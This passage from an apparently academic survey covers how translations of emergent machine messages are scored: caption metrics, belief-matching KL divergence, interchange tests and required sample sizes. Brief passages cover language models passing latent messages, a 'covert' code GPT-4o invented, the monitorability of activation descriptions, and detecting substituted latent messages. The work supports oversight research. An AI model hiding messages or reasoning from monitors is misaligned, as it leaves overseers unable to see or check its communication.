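Paired data also changes what the translator learns. A translator trained on pairs estimates how probable each caption is given the message and writes a probable one. This prevents consistent mix-ups, such as elephants for zebras, if the message distinguishes them, because the pairs show which animal goes with which message. But training on pairs also equates the meaning of the message with the caption. If the speaker signals something unrelated to what annotators write, the message doesn't change the probability of any caption, and the translator writes the most typical one. If the speaker signals that a picture is bright and cluttered, and such pictures often show kitchens, the translator learns to write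 "a kitchen". That will often be right for new images and will raise the reference score, even though the speaker was signaling brightness and clutter.

### Matching single words with concepts

*Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) replaces captions with a list of concepts, such as "red" or "triangle", and scores how well single symbols match them. It counts how often each symbol occurs in messages about each concept, then pairs symbols with concepts so that the pairs' total count is as large as possible and no symbol or concept is used twice. The score is that total divided by a sum over all rounds, to which each round adds its number of symbols or its number of concepts, whichever is larger.

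In the card game, each symbol fits the card nine times in ten. For 100 red and 100 blue cards, the best pairing is symbol 7 with red and symbol 4 with blue. It accounts for 180 of the 200 rounds, so it scores 0.9. The method also produces a small dictionary and lists its defects: symbols that stand for several concepts, symbols without a concept, and concepts without a symbol.

Scores in the paper ranged from 0.23 to 0.73, and both extremes came from the same game with artificial objects. When the speaker had to convey one property, the score was 0.73 and the agents classified 92% of objects correctly. With combinations of up to four properties, the score dropped to 0.23 but the agents still classified 77% correctly, so the messages clearly conveyed more than the dictionary captured. The agents may have used symbols whose meaning depends on the rest of the message, or symbols that stand for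 combinations of properties. A one-to-one dictionary cannot represent either.

The method needs a complete list of concepts for every object, which is available for an artificial world but not for photographs. It also gives no credit for content outside the list.

### True content that captions omit

Caption scores have the same gap, though it is harder to see because nobody writes down which things captions mention. Chen and colleagues model it by giving each word a probability p that an annotator uses it when the thing it describes is in the picture. This probability is high for "elephant" and low for "bright". If annotators choose independently, the chance that none of five captions mentions a true detail is (1 − p)⁵. A detail that one annotator in ten would mention is missing from all five captions 59% of the time. With forty captions that falls to 1.5%, but most images have only five.

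A translation that includes a detail missing from the reference descriptions usually loses points, since the extra words match nothing. Machine protocols may consist largely of such details. In the Category game, all ten images show the same kind of object, and Levy and colleagues suspect that their agents relied on camera angle, background and object size. If so, a faithful translation would be something like "large, seen from the side, pale background" and would get a BLEU score near zero. The actual translations from that game read like "Two men are playing a video game together" and scored 7.41.

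Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, tested whether messages contain visual information that caption scores miss. They trained agents on COCO images and a translator on message-caption pairs, as Yao and colleagues had done. For each image, they picked one image that looked similar and one that didn't, then checked whether the translated message agreed better with the similar image's captions. They limited how much the two images could differ in how closely their captions matched the original's. With a loose limit of 0.20, the translation matched the similar image better in 73.6% of cases. With a strict limit of 0.02, it did so in 55.4%, where chance is 50%.

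For comparison, they fine-tuned an image generator to draw a picture from each message and checked which candidate the drawing resembled. Accuracy with the drawings fell much less, from 70.8% to 63.3%. The messages therefore distinguished pictures that their captions did not.

The test may exaggerate the size of the difference. The speaker sees images through a pretrained vision network called DINOv2, and Omoto and Taniguchi use the same network to compare the drawings with the candidates, which may favor the drawings. The drop for translations is also partly built into the test. If two images have similar captions, comparing a text with those captions can't separate the images well, even if the text describes the right one perfectly. But an evaluator who relies on captions has the same problem, and can't reward a translator for conveying a difference between images that their captions don't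 capture.

### Details guessed from the habits of captions

A caption score can also reward a translator for adding things that the message doesn't contain. Suppose a message conveys only that there is a laptop on a table. When the speaker sends this message, the caption is "a table with a laptop and a mouse" 60% of the time and "a table with a laptop" the other 40%. A translator can then score higher by always adding the mouse, even though the message doesn't convey it.

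| Translation | BLEU if the caption has the mouse | BLEU if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a table with a laptop" | 54.9 | 100 | 72.9 |
| "a table with a laptop and a mouse" | 100 | 51.7 | 80.7 |

The translator that always adds the mouse scores almost eight points higher. In this example, guessing raises the average score when more than about 52% of captions mention a mouse. Comparing a translator with one that sees only the context can reveal such guesses.

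Systems that write captions directly from images also name objects that aren't there. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found such objects in between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions, depending on the system. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one system wrote that she was sitting on a bench. There was no bench, but the caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, an overlap metric that gives more weight to rare phrases. A caption that didn't mention a bench scored 0.54. METEOR scored the caption without the bench slightly higher.

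Training a captioning system to maximize CIDEr often made it invent more objects. One system's CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of its captions with invented objects rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. An evaluator should therefore be wary of scoring a translator with the same metric it was trained to maximize.

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed CHAIR, a check that counts the objects a text mentions that are in neither the image's captions nor its object labels. Researchers still use it, for example in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026). CHAIR would catch the mouse that Levy and colleagues found. But if the picture had contained a mouse, the same guess would have passed, though it would have been an equally unfounded translation.

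Messages are often much vaguer than their translations. In a separate check, Levy and colleagues used images with only one kind of object and sorted them into 12 broad classes, such as animals. Only 23% of the messages had more than 90% of their images in a single class. Many messages therefore don't identify even the broad class of object in the picture, while the translations mention sheep, skateboards and buses.

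A faithful translation of a vague message is also vague, but captions never are, because the people who wrote them could see the picture. In the card game, the right translation of symbol 7 is "a card that is probably red". If the caption is "a red card", only three of the translation's six words match. A translator that writes "a red card" instead gets full marks nine times in ten, so it scores higher by overstating what the speaker conveyed.

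### What captions are still good for

Chen and colleagues had collected more than a million COCO captions by 2015, and scoring a new translator against them takes only computing time. Anyone with the same captions and code gets the same result. The other criteria need people to play the game, a model of what readers believe, or a second translator.

These scores also don't depend on the listener. Yao and colleagues point out that game accuracy can be low because the listener hasn't learned to read the messages yet. In one of their setups, the translation score and the protocol's usefulness for training language models had both leveled off after about 300 training steps, while the listener was still picking the right image only about half the time.

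Comparing translations with captions can reveal an error that a measure of information loss misses. The card-game translator that swaps "red" and "blue" loses no information, but it agrees with the captions in only one round out of ten. Any consistent swap of this kind lowers the reference score, as long as annotators use the swapped words.

A reference score is most useful for comparing two translators of the same protocol, on the same images and with the same code. Besides the usual baselines, the evaluator should report the scores of a fixed sentence and of a human caption held back from the references. A higher score does not establish that people find the text better. Machine-translation researchers test that by comparing metrics with human ratings. If one translator beats the other by a few points of BLEU, the evaluator can examine some of the sentences where it scored higher, identify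 the details that raised the score, and check whether those details change when the message does.

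## Scoring by the beliefs a translation induces

The belief score compares a translation with the original message, rather than with captions, by working out what a listener could conclude from each about the speaker's situation. Andreas and colleagues proposed this criterion, based on the idea from semantics that two messages mean much the same if they lead listeners to similar beliefs about the world. The idea applies to a vector of 64 numbers as well as to a sentence.

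They also considered defining a message's meaning by the action it leads to, but decided against it because a text can produce the right action through a false belief, and they wanted translations to help people understand the agents as well as work with them.

### From a message to a belief

A listener usually knows something before the message arrives, such as which two pictures are on offer. Call this the context, c. The belief that the message m should produce about the speaker's state x follows from Bayes' rule:

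β(x | m, c) = p(m | x) · p(x, c) / Σ p(m | x′) · p(x′, c), summed over all states x′

Here p(m | x) is how often the speaker sends m in state x, and p(x, c) is how often that state and context occur together. In the card game, when red and blue cards are equally common, a listener who receives a 7 should assign red a probability of 0.9. If 80% of the cards are red, the probability should be 0.97 after a 7 and 0.31 after a 4.

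The evaluator uses the same formula to calculate the belief after a phrase, but with people's habits in place of the agent's. This requires knowing how often people say "reddish" when they see each kind of card. So the method needs records of agents playing with agents and of people playing with people, but nobody has to match the two sets of records.

The formula describes an ideal listener, and the native listener may fall short of it. *Emergent Communication* (2022), a study of overfitting in Lewis's signaling game, splits a listener's loss into the ambiguity of the messages and the gap between the listener's belief and the Bayesian one. The formula describes the native listener exactly only if this gap is zero. Researchers can inspect some agents' beliefs more directly. In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020), the listener uses each message to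 predict what it will observe next, and researchers can display the prediction as a picture.

### Averaging over contexts

Two messages can produce nearly the same belief in one context and different beliefs in another. Suppose an agent sends symbol 12 for 80% of dark greens, 20% of light greens and 1% of reds, while people say "green" for half of dark and light greens and 1% of reds. The listener sees two color swatches, which are equally likely to be the target. If the swatches are dark green and red, the listener's belief that the target is dark green is 0.988 after the symbol and 0.980 after the word, a divergence of 0.002 bits. If the swatches are dark green and light green, the beliefs are 0.8 and 0.5, a divergence of 0.28 bits.

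The score q of a text t as a translation of m is therefore an average over contexts:

q(m, t) = Σ p(x, c | m, t) · KL(β(m, c) ‖ β(t, c)), summed over all states x and contexts c

A lower score is better, and zero means that message and text always produce the same belief. The weight p(x, c | m, t) is proportional to p(x, c) · p(m | x) · p(t | x), so it is large for rounds in which the agent is likely to send m and a person in the same position is likely to say t.

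In the example, "green" scores 0.16 bits if both pairs of swatches are equally common, and 0.04 bits if nine pairs in ten contain the red swatch. The translation is the same in both cases, so a belief score means little without a description of the alternatives.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) shows how large this effect can be, using Anthropic's method of describing a model's activations in words. The reader was the network that converts descriptions back into activations, and the winner of each comparison was the description it placed closer to the real activation. The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Against a fluent rival that differed in one false claim, it won only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points, 35 cases), where chance is 50%. Denamganaï had to assume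 that the original descriptions were true. A human reader, who never sees the activation, would probably do worse than the network. To test whether a translation gets details right, an evaluator should therefore include alternatives that differ in only one detail.

### Finding the phrase with the lowest score

The sums in q run over every possible state and context, which is impossible for photographs or road positions. Andreas and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

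1. Draw a large number of rounds from the game, each with a speaker's state and a listener's context.
2. For each round, keep the context and draw other states that the speaker could have been in. These are the distractors.
3. Calculate how likely the message and the candidate phrase are in the true state and in each distractor. Rescale each set of numbers to sum to 1, which gives two beliefs, and compute the KL divergence between them.
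4. Average the divergences, with more weight on rounds where both the message and the phrase are likely.
5. Do this for every phrase on a fixed list, and choose the phrase with the lowest average.

In a talk, Andreas and colleagues illustrate the last step with four candidates, including "going north" and "after you", whose divergences are between 0.2 and 9.7.

The probabilities in step 3 come from two fitted models. One network learns to imitate the agent's messages using only the agent's current observation, and another learns from human records which phrase people use in which state. Andreas and colleagues added random noise to the agents' channel during training, which spreads each message over a range of nearby vectors and makes the estimates smoother. The phrase lists are short: single words that occur at least five times in a collection of color names, the 50 most frequent word pairs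 in descriptions of birds, and every message that people sent more than three times in the driving game.

The obvious alternative is to choose the phrase that people most often say in situations where the agent sends the message. Andreas and colleagues use this as a baseline because it resembles conventional machine translation. The baseline fails when people and agents talk about different things. In the talk's example, most people who see a difficult formula say "not sure", so the baseline can translate a machine's "yes" as "not sure".

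Suppose that people in the card game say "a card" 70% of the time, whatever the color, and "probably red" for 27% of red cards and 3% of blue ones. When the agent sends a 7, a person would say "a card" in 70% of rounds and "probably red" in about 25%. The baseline therefore chooses "a card", which gives no information about the color. Belief matching chooses "probably red", which produces a belief of exactly 0.9 that the card is red, even though people use the phrase for only 15% of cards.

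Andreas and colleagues state the general version as their Proposition 2. Suppose different people use different strategies with no phrases in common, and one strategy has an exact counterpart for every machine message while the others have none. The criterion then always picks phrases from the matching strategy, however rare it is. In the driving game, some people might give their position on the map and others their position relative to something else. If the agents report map positions, the translations will too. The proposition doesn't cover the more likely case in which no human strategy matches exactly. In that case the translator picks the nearest phrase for each message separately, so the result may mix strategies.

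The procedure returns a phrase even when nothing on the list fits. An evaluator should report the value of q with each translation, since a best phrase that scores 2 bits suggests that the list has no good one.

### Vague text and overconfident text

KL divergence depends on the order in which the two beliefs are compared. The score q puts the belief from the original message first, so it measures how badly the text misleads someone about states that the message leaves open. The table applies both orders to symbol 7, which, read correctly, gives a belief of 0.9 in red.

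| Belief in red after the translation | Divergence as in q (bits) | Reversed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 0.9999 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.15 |

A text that doesn't mention the color has a divergence of 0.53 bits, while one that makes the reader certain of red has an infinite divergence. With the order reversed, the divergence for certainty is at most 0.15 bits, and "a red card" scores better than a text that omits the color. The criterion appears as "rkl", a common abbreviation for reverse KL, in the notes with Andreas and colleagues' code, so anyone who reuses the code should check which direction it computes.

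The minimum probability that evaluators set to avoid infinite values can change the ranking. If the minimum is 0.01, the overconfident text counts as a belief of 0.99 and scores much better than the uninformative text. At 0.001 the two score the same, and at 0.0001 the overconfident text scores worse. Evaluators should therefore state the minimum they used and check whether a different one changes the ranking.

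The direction used in q suits messages from an uncertain speaker. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2020) discusses someone who estimates the number of guests at a party. This person is sure that it was between 40 and 100, thinks 70 most likely, and gives 80% probability to the range from 60 to 80. "Between 60 and 80" excludes numbers that the speaker considers possible, so a literal listener's belief is infinitely far from the speaker's. "Between 40 and 100" avoids this but doesn't convey that 70 is more likely than 95. "Around 70" does convey it, and excludes nothing nearby. A phrase list for translating machine messages should include hedged expressions like this one, because an uncertain message may have no unhedged match.

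If the speaker knows the exact state, the divergence simplifies to −log of the probability that the listener gives to that state, which measures how surprised the listener would be to learn it. *Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points this out for numbers, using the same divergence as the cost of a number word.

### Measuring beliefs through guesses

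The value of q comes from models of how agents and people talk. Andreas and colleagues used a guessing game to test whether the translations lead readers to correct beliefs. A reader gets the translated message and two possible states, and guesses which one the speaker was in. Random guessing is right half the time.

Andreas and colleagues used a model human as the reader. It scores how well a sentence fits a state and treats the sentence as an unordered collection of words. They report that it matches the judgments of real people in 83% of cases for colors and 77% for both birds and driving. The table gives their figures for how often readers guessed correctly.

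| | Colors | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's messages, read by the model human | | | |
| Random phrase | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Most likely phrase | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Belief matching | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Human messages, read by the agent | | | |
| Random message | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Most likely message | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Belief matching | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| No translation | | | |
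| Agent to agent | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Human to model human | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Belief matching did best in every comparison. With the agent speaking, it closed 72% of the gap between chance and the native listener's score for colors, 56% for birds and 20% for driving. Some of the shortfall is due to the model human that reads the translations, which makes mistakes even with messages people wrote. In the driving game, choosing the most likely phrase did worse than choosing a random one in both directions, but the table gives no margins of error, so this could be chance.

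The figures for the model human's agreement with real people, 83%, 77% and 77%, are identical to the last row of the table, which shows how often the model human correctly identifies a human speaker's state. The agreement may therefore be with human speakers. If so, nobody has checked whether human listeners would make the same guesses as the model human, or whether they would read machine translations the same way. The comparison with the baseline may also favor belief matching, because the translator's model of human phrases and the model human both learned from the same kind of human data and could share its errors.

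A guess also reveals little about a belief. In the card game, readers who give red a probability of 0.6, 0.9 or 1 after seeing a 7 all bet on red and win nine times in ten. The guessing game therefore scores them equally, although their belief scores are 0.33 bits, zero and infinity respectively.

Asking readers for probabilities solves this if the scoring rule is proper, meaning that people get their highest expected score by reporting what they actually believe. One proper rule is the logarithmic rule, which sets the penalty at −log₂ of the probability the reader gave to the state that turned out to be true. After a 7, the average penalty is 0.47 bits for a reader who reports 0.9 and 0.80 bits for one who reports 0.6. The difference, 0.33 bits, is the KL divergence. An evaluator can therefore estimate the belief score from ordinary rounds by taking the average penalty of people who read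 the translations and subtracting that of an ideal listener to the original messages.

*ElicitationGPT* (2024) applies proper scoring rules to written text. It queries ChatGPT to turn a text and the corresponding true text into lists of values, then scores one list against the other. Caption scores give a translator an incentive to add a mouse that wasn't in the message. Such a rule would remove that incentive, as long as the language model reads the text correctly.

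### How much reward a low score guarantees

The belief score ignores what the listener does. Andreas and colleagues' Proposition 1 connects the two for a simple game with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1. If the translation has a score of at most D, measured in nats, and the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward, then

expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward without − √(2D)

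The proof compares the original belief with the reader's belief in one context. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching beliefs changes an action's expected reward by at most δ. The native listener takes the best action under the original belief. Under the reader's belief, that action's expected reward is at most δ lower, and the reader's preferred action does at least as well. Under the original belief, the expected reward of the reader's action may be lower by up to another δ, so the reader loses at most 2δ compared with the native listener.

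Pinsker's inequality bounds δ by the square root of half the KL divergence. Jensen's inequality extends this bound to averages over contexts, and doubling the resulting √(D/2) gives √(2D).

The guarantee is weak unless D is tiny. When D is 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) or more, the permitted loss is at least 1, the whole range of rewards, so the proposition rules out no possible loss. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires D below 0.005 nats. For symbol 7, the reader's belief in red then has to be between about 0.87 and 0.93. The next table compares the guarantee with actual losses in two versions of the card game.

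| Belief in red after a 7 | D (nats) | Largest loss allowed | Loss if any correct bet pays 1 | Loss if red pays 0.6 and blue pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.226 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 1.758 | no guarantee | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The guarantee covers every game with rewards in this range, so it looks far too cautious in the ordinary game, where a reader with a belief of 0.6 loses nothing. In a game where a correct bet on blue earns a larger reward, the same reader switches to blue and loses 0.44 on average.

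The proof also has a gap. The score q weights contexts by how likely the message and the phrase are to occur together. The reward depends on how often each context occurs when the agent sends the message, regardless of what people would have said there. The proof bounds the average difference in belief using the weights from q, then applies this bound to averages that use other weights. This step is valid if the listener's context is independent of the speaker's state, but in a referential game the two are dependent because both players see the same pictures.

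A small example shows that the guarantee can fail. An agent and a listener play half their rounds in London and half in Dallas, and both know where they are. The agent sees a ball that is equally likely to be round or oval, and the listener guesses its shape. In both cities, the agent sends symbol 3 for 99% of round balls and 1% of oval ones. People in London say "football" for 99% of round balls and 1% of oval ones, and people in Dallas do the opposite. If a translator renders symbol 3 as "football", listeners who understand the word as the locals do are right 99% of the time in London and 1% in Dallas. Their overall accuracy is 50%, compared with 99% for the native listener, so the translation lowers accuracy by 49 percentage points.

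In Dallas, the symbol and the word rarely occur together, so q gives Dallas only 2% of the weight. The score is 0.089 nats, which should limit the loss to 0.42. If each context is instead weighted by how often it occurs with the symbol, the average divergence is 2.25 nats, and the formula correctly gives no guarantee. An evaluator can repair the proposition by using these weights. They also fit Andreas and colleagues' verbal description of q, which refers to contexts where the message is likely to occur.

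The proposition covers a single exchange with an ideally rational reader. Andreas and colleagues measured rewards directly for the driving game, where cars exchange messages over many steps.

### What the criterion takes for granted

An evaluator can only compute a belief over a known list of states with known probabilities. The card game and a game with two pictures both have such a list. For a message between language models, someone would have to decide what the possible states are, and the score ignores any distinction that the list leaves out. Denamganaï raises a related objection to representing truth as a probability distribution. If a distribution gives weight to several descriptions, an evaluator can't tell whether they are all true or whether only one is true and nobody knows which. "The car is near the junction" and "the car is heading north" can both be true, so their probabilities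 shouldn't have to sum to one. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each claim avoids this problem.

UniReps' *Neural Babel* avoids probabilities by using a game in which a message picks out objects. The speaker sees five objects, some selected by a rule such as "red and circle", and sends a vector of 12 numbers. The listener decides whether each object was selected, and is right 99.56% of the time. A translator turns the vector into a rule of up to three words. It produced the original rule in 38.17% of cases, and a rule that selects the same objects in 43.24%. "Red" and "circle" can pick out the same objects, so counting both as correct makes sense if the aim is to preserve what the listener concludes in that round.

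A third measure, which gives 51.44%, accepts any rule that covers all the selected objects, even if it also covers others. It does not penalize vagueness, so a rule that fits every object would always pass. The KL divergence penalizes such a rule for all the information it fails to convey.

The criterion also assumes that readers use Bayes' rule to combine a text with what they already know. When 80% of the cards are red, the correct belief in red after a 4 is 0.31. A reader who takes "probably blue" to mean a 10% chance of red, without thinking about the deck, is 0.24 bits off. The phrase is a perfect translation with any deck for Bayesian readers, but readers who take words at face value would need a different phrase for each deck.

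A reader who interprets each word by applying Bayes' rule to the speaker's habits also loses the least information. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) derives this for family words and shows that any other interpretation adds a loss equal to its average KL divergence from the Bayesian one. So if q comes from a formula, it describes a reader who knows exactly how people use each phrase. Finding out whether actual readers come close requires testing them.

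### Language models as simulated readers

Andreas and colleagues' model of a human could handle single words and short phrases, while language models can handle whole paragraphs. Researchers already use language models to estimate what a text leads people to believe, though the methods below come from work on ordinary language rather than machine protocols.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) simulates a reader in two steps. A language model first extracts the possible answers to a question from a text, then assigns a probability to each. Together, these probabilities form the kind of belief that q requires. To score a translated message, an evaluator could ask such a reader about the speaker's situation and compare its answers with the probabilities that the original message justifies, which still have to come from records of what the speaker observed when it sent similar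 messages.

A language model may answer questions from general knowledge instead of from the text. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) judges translations between human languages by whether a model can answer questions from them. It has the model copy its answers from the text so that it doesn't rely on general knowledge. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of science news, has simulated readers answer the same questions before and after reading, so that an evaluator can subtract what they already knew. These readers can't look at the original article while they answer, which makes their mistakes more like those of people.

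*KnowledgeGain* also adjusts its simulated readers to match human ones. The researchers recorded how often human participants answered each question correctly, incorrectly or with "I don't know", then tuned the simulator to minimize the KL divergence between the human and simulated answers. This is a stricter test than agreement on a choice between two states, because a simulator that is right as often as people but never answers "I don't know" fails it. An evaluator of machine messages would have to repeat the tuning with translated messages, which can be stranger than science news.

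Belief scores can also depend on how the evaluator reads the language model's belief, even when the translations, questions and model are the same. The evaluator can use the probabilities the model gives to the first word of its answer, or have it write an answer or a number. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which first-word probabilities and written answers disagreed on multiple-choice questions. It also found that when a model's internal probabilities are already well calibrated, the numbers it writes out can be worse. Evaluators should therefore fix the method before comparing translators, and test it on messages for which the correct belief is known, such as those of the card game.

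## Interchange tests: putting translated messages into play

A reader can get roughly the right belief from a translation and still fail at the task, for example because the translation leaves out a detail the next move depends on. An interchange test can catch this because it measures how well players do when translated messages replace the originals.

### The design

The full design tries agents and people in both roles.

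| Speaker | Listener | What the listener receives | What the result provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | Original messages | The ceiling for the protocol |
| Person | Person | Natural language | How well people do the task in their own language |
| Agent | Person | Messages translated into text | The translator's score |
| Person | Agent | Text translated into messages | The reverse translator's score |
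| Either | The other | Translations chosen at random | The floor |

*Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024) combined people and models in this way, but they communicated only in English, without a translator. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) tested communication from person to agent, also without a translator. It described preset routes in the protocol's own symbols and had an agent follow them.

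The scores are easier to compare as a share of the available gain. If T is the outcome with the translation, R the outcome with random translations and N the outcome of the native pair, then

recovered share = (T − R) / (N − R)

In the test by Lazaridou and colleagues, people chose the right image in 68% of 298 games that the native listener had won. Given a floor of 50%, the recovered share is 36%, with a range of about 25% to 47% from sampling error alone.

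The baseline can be higher than chance if people understand part of the protocol without a translation. Carmeli and colleagues asked 15 people to pick the flag, out of ten, that GPT-4o had described in a code it had invented. The participants didn't know the codes, but they picked the right flag 43% of the time from a single word of an efficient code and 31% of the time from a covert one, compared with 10% for guessing. A translator of the efficient code would therefore have to raise their accuracy above 43% to show that it helped.

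Messages may go one way or both ways. In one of Gazzaev and colleagues' tasks, one agent knows which entry of a code table it needs and has to send a request to a second agent, which has the table and has to send back the code. Every answer was correct when the agents exchanged both messages, compared with 10.8% when they had a single exchange just before the answer. If a translator got each direction right 70% of the time, the pair would succeed in about half of such games, and the result wouldn't show which direction was at fault, so it is better to test the two directions separately first.

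The number of steps matters for a similar reason. If a game takes five messages and each translation is right 95% of the time, all five are right in only 77% of games. But a later message can correct an earlier one, so a single error may do less harm in a long game.

The evaluator also has to choose the listener. A native listener that reads vectors can't read English, so the listener for translated text has to be a person, a model of a human player or a language model. A listener that keeps learning during the test may learn to compensate for the translator's mistakes, while a frozen one may fail only because the text is unlike anything in its training. Replaying recorded games is cheaper than using live players and tests every translator in the same situations, but the recorded players can't respond to the translated messages.

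### The driving game

Andreas and colleagues ran an interchange test with the game in which two cars have to avoid a collision. They paid pairs of online workers to play 382 games on five road layouts, each an eight-by-eight grid. The players were told that they were driving in thick fog but could talk to the other driver. Messages had one to three words, and at each step a car could move forward or back, turn left or right, or wait. The players exchanged more than 2,000 messages. Andreas and colleagues used 282 of the games for training and held out the other 100 for testing.

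The test covers only translation from human to agent. Andreas and colleagues replayed one person's moves and messages exactly as recorded, translated each message into a vector, and gave the vectors to an agent driving the other car.

| Pair | Reward | Completion rate | Share of the reward gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and agent | 1.93 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Replayed human and agent, belief matching | 1.54 | 0.67 | 33% |
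| Replayed human and agent, most likely message | 1.49 | 0.67 | 24% |
| Replayed human and agent, random message | 1.35 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Human and human | not reported | 0.77 | not applicable |

The native pair earns 0.58 more points of reward than the random translation. Belief matching recovers 0.19 of that gap, and choosing the most likely message recovers 0.14. Both methods have the same completion rate, so the case for belief matching in this test rests on a 0.05 difference in reward, for which the paper gives no margin of error.

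The recovered shares may be too low, because the two agents in the native pair were both live and could give way to each other, an advantage no translator could provide. The replayed driver enters the intersection at the recorded moment whatever the agent does, and may wait for a car that was only there in the original game. A fairer ceiling would be how well a live agent does when paired with a replay of one side of a recorded game between two agents, with the original messages.

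Nobody in this test reads a translated machine message. The driving game's only evidence on machine-to-human translation comes from the guessing test, where the model human identified the speaker's state 57% of the time. In the color and bird games, the task is to guess the speaker's target, so those guessing results also count as interchange results.

### How many games a comparison needs

Outcomes are noisy, and small differences between translators take many games to establish. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of games per translator is approximately

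n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For completion rates of 0.67 and 0.64, the formula gives about 3,900 games per translator. With 100 games each, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 7%. A second translator would have to reach about 0.81 before 100 games each could reliably distinguish it from one at 0.64. Even the difference between the native pair and the random translation, 0.71 against 0.64, requires about 700 games in each group.

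Using the same recorded games for both translators reduces the number of games needed, because only games with different outcomes count. If the two translators lead to different outcomes in 10% of games, about 870 games are enough to detect the same three-point difference. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a paired test of this kind to compare ways of connecting language models. For Qwen3-4B, a gap of 1.81 percentage points on the ARC-Easy science questions was statistically significant, but a gap of 8.08 points on GPQA, which has far fewer questions, was not.

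The choice of task has an even larger effect on the number of games needed. In Cheng and colleagues' game with invented names and signal words, the receiver got 100% with the real message and about 25% with an irrelevant one. Detecting a tenth of that gap, or 7.5 points, takes about 640 games per translator when the success rate is near 60%. In the driving game, a tenth of the gap in completion rates is 0.7 points, and detecting it takes about 73,000 games per translator.

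To support the claim that a translation works as well as the original, an evaluator can use an equivalence test, which requires fixing a margin in advance and showing that the difference lies inside it. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test will usually fail to find one. Cheng and colleagues ran an equivalence test on matched and mismatched messages with a margin of 2.8 points, the gain that the LatentMAS paper had reported over agents that communicate in text. Showing that a translation comes within three points of the native completion rate of 0.71 would take about 3,900 games in each group, even if the true rates were identical.

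### Giving language models text instead of hidden states

The nearest thing to an interchange test for latent messages between language models is a variant of Interlat that Du and colleagues call "Text". The receiver gets the sender's plan in words instead of hidden states, and the rest of the interaction stays the same. The table shows success rates on simulated household tasks, in environments that occurred in training (seen) or did not (unseen). The floor for the shares is the success rate without a message.

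| Receiver and tasks | No message | Plan as text | Hidden states | Share recovered by the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, seen | 62.14% | 64.29% | 70.48% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unseen | 62.19% | 62.44% | 65.42% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, seen | 50.48% | 54.52% | 61.19% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, unseen | 44.03% | 47.26% | 57.46% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, seen | 63.57% | 62.86% | 70.71% | −10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unseen | 58.40% | 60.82% | 70.90% | 19% |

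The text recovered less than half of the benefit in every case, including 30% on the mathematics problems in MATH. These are averages of three runs, and some of the gains from the text are no larger than the variation between runs, so the individual percentages are rough.

A low share doesn't prove that the words are a poor translation, because the receiver was trained to use hidden states. Du and colleagues did replace part of the hidden states with the plan's words during training. They describe the Text variant's training conditions as matched, but this doesn't make clear whether they retrained the receiver on whole plans.

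Retraining the listener can inflate the recovered share, as another pair of their results shows. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained from the start to follow written plans succeeded in 67.14% of seen tasks, which looks like a recovered share of 60% against the figures in the table. But a model trained without any plans succeeded in 65.71%, so the plan added only 1.43 points for the retrained model, less than the 2.15 points it added in the Text variant. An evaluator who retrains the listener on translations should therefore also retrain one without messages and use its result as the floor.

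The plan is also the sender's own wording, and a translator that read the hidden states might convey more. An evaluator could test such a translator with LatentMAS, a system introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) in which agents pass on key-value caches. Its debug mode converts an agent's latent thoughts into readable text, which *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) describes as parallel text probes for inspection. Giving the next agent this text in place of the cache would show whether the text contains what that agent needs.

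Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in words, and researchers have already put these descriptions to use. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on facts such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. The model received either the essay or descriptions of four to eight activations from randomly chosen points in it. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it answered more accurately from the descriptions, so they evidently contained information that the model couldn't or wouldn't provide from the essay alone. However, the test doesn't give a recovered share, because it had no listener that received the activations themselves.

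In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) read facts out of caches by scoring a fixed set of possible answers. They detected 93.1% of substituted messages, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, by comparing these facts with what the sender had publicly stated. This shows that a trained reader can extract the facts, but not that the receiving agent could do its job with them, because the reader's answers never reach the agent.

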